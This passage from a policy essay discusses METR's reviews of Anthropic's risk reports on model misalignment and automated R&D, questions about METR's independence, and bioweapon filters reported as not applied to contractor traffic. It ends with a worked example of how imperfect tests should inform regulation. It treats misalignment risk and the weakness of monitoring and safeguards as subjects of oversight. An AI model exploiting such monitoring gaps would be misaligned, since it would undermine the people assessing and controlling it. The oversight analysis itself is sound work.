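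METR's October review examined Anthropic's argument for a broader claim. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low". It had called the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions.

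Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they based this more on the limits of the models' abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

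This makes the reassuring conclusion rather fragile. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion depends on an upper limit on what they can do, and METR had been unable to establish one for Mythos 5 by testing alone. The June tests covered software and research, so they don't contradict the October judgment. But evaluations are worst at supporting claims about upper limits, and the argument for safety will get weaker as models improve.

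METR was more critical of Anthropic on automated research, which could speed up AI development so much that people can't control it. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

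That threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a certain speed-up. A forecast can trigger safeguards in time, when a test after training might come too late. But outsiders can hardly check what a company expects. METR saw far more internal data for its November assessment of the speed-up than for the October review, but other researchers still have to take much of its judgment on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

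A month before the October review, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not one, because it is too small, it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR itself discloses that it shares a building with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to give up an audit.

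The objection about authority is hard to answer. The one about independence is fair in principle, although METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR's terms have also improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto their risk analysis. Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, but a law could make them compulsory.

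Comparing companies is even harder. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such statements let readers judge how much is missing without seeing the redacted material.

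Outside reviewers also need to check whether a company carries out the safeguards that its evaluations call for, because capability scores can't show this. Anthropic began using filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, after its tests couldn't rule out the danger. The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, those filters didn't run on any traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The evaluation led to the right decision, but the company didn't apply it everywhere.

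### Waiting for better tests or acting on weak ones

Some people want to delay binding decisions until the tests improve. A law that required a certain score on SWE-bench Verified before release would have rewarded memorised answers. Early rules can also be hard to remove, and several commenters on the California draft doubted that the state had the technical expertise to write good ones. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for almost three weeks under a process whose standards outsiders could not examine.

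Others see uncertainty as a reason for caution. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies know far more about their products than the public does, so useful evidence may not appear unless the law requires it. They cite the Stern Review, a British study of climate change, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of the world's annual output, while failing to act could cost 5% to 20%. The comparison gives only limited support for acting before all the evidence is in, because climate economists had decades of measurements to work with and nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI.

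How accurate a test has to be depends on what a government does with the result. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. About 44% of the models it flags are dangerous, compared with about 3.6% of those that pass. Although the test is poor, a flagged model is about 12 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes.

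Suppose also that a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm on average, and that safeguards would prevent all of it. Monitoring that costs $20 million is then worth requiring whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. Even models that pass the test exceed that threshold, so waiting for a better test before requiring monitoring would be a mistake. If the safeguards cost $100 million, the threshold is 10%, and the government should require them only for models that the test flags. If the only safeguard is to block the release, at a cost of $600 million, the threshold is 60%, and a single flag isn't enough to justify blocking it.

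People who want to wait can fairly object that no one has measured how often these tests are wrong. This objection is much stronger against blocking a model than against requiring disclosure, access for evaluators or monitoring, because those measures are less burdensome and would help to measure the error rate.

For the most consequential decisions, a government could require a second test. If the second test had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, a model flagged by both would have about an 84% chance of being dangerous, enough to justify blocking it in this example. Two tests that shared the same tasks or the same weak scaffold would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add much less evidence.
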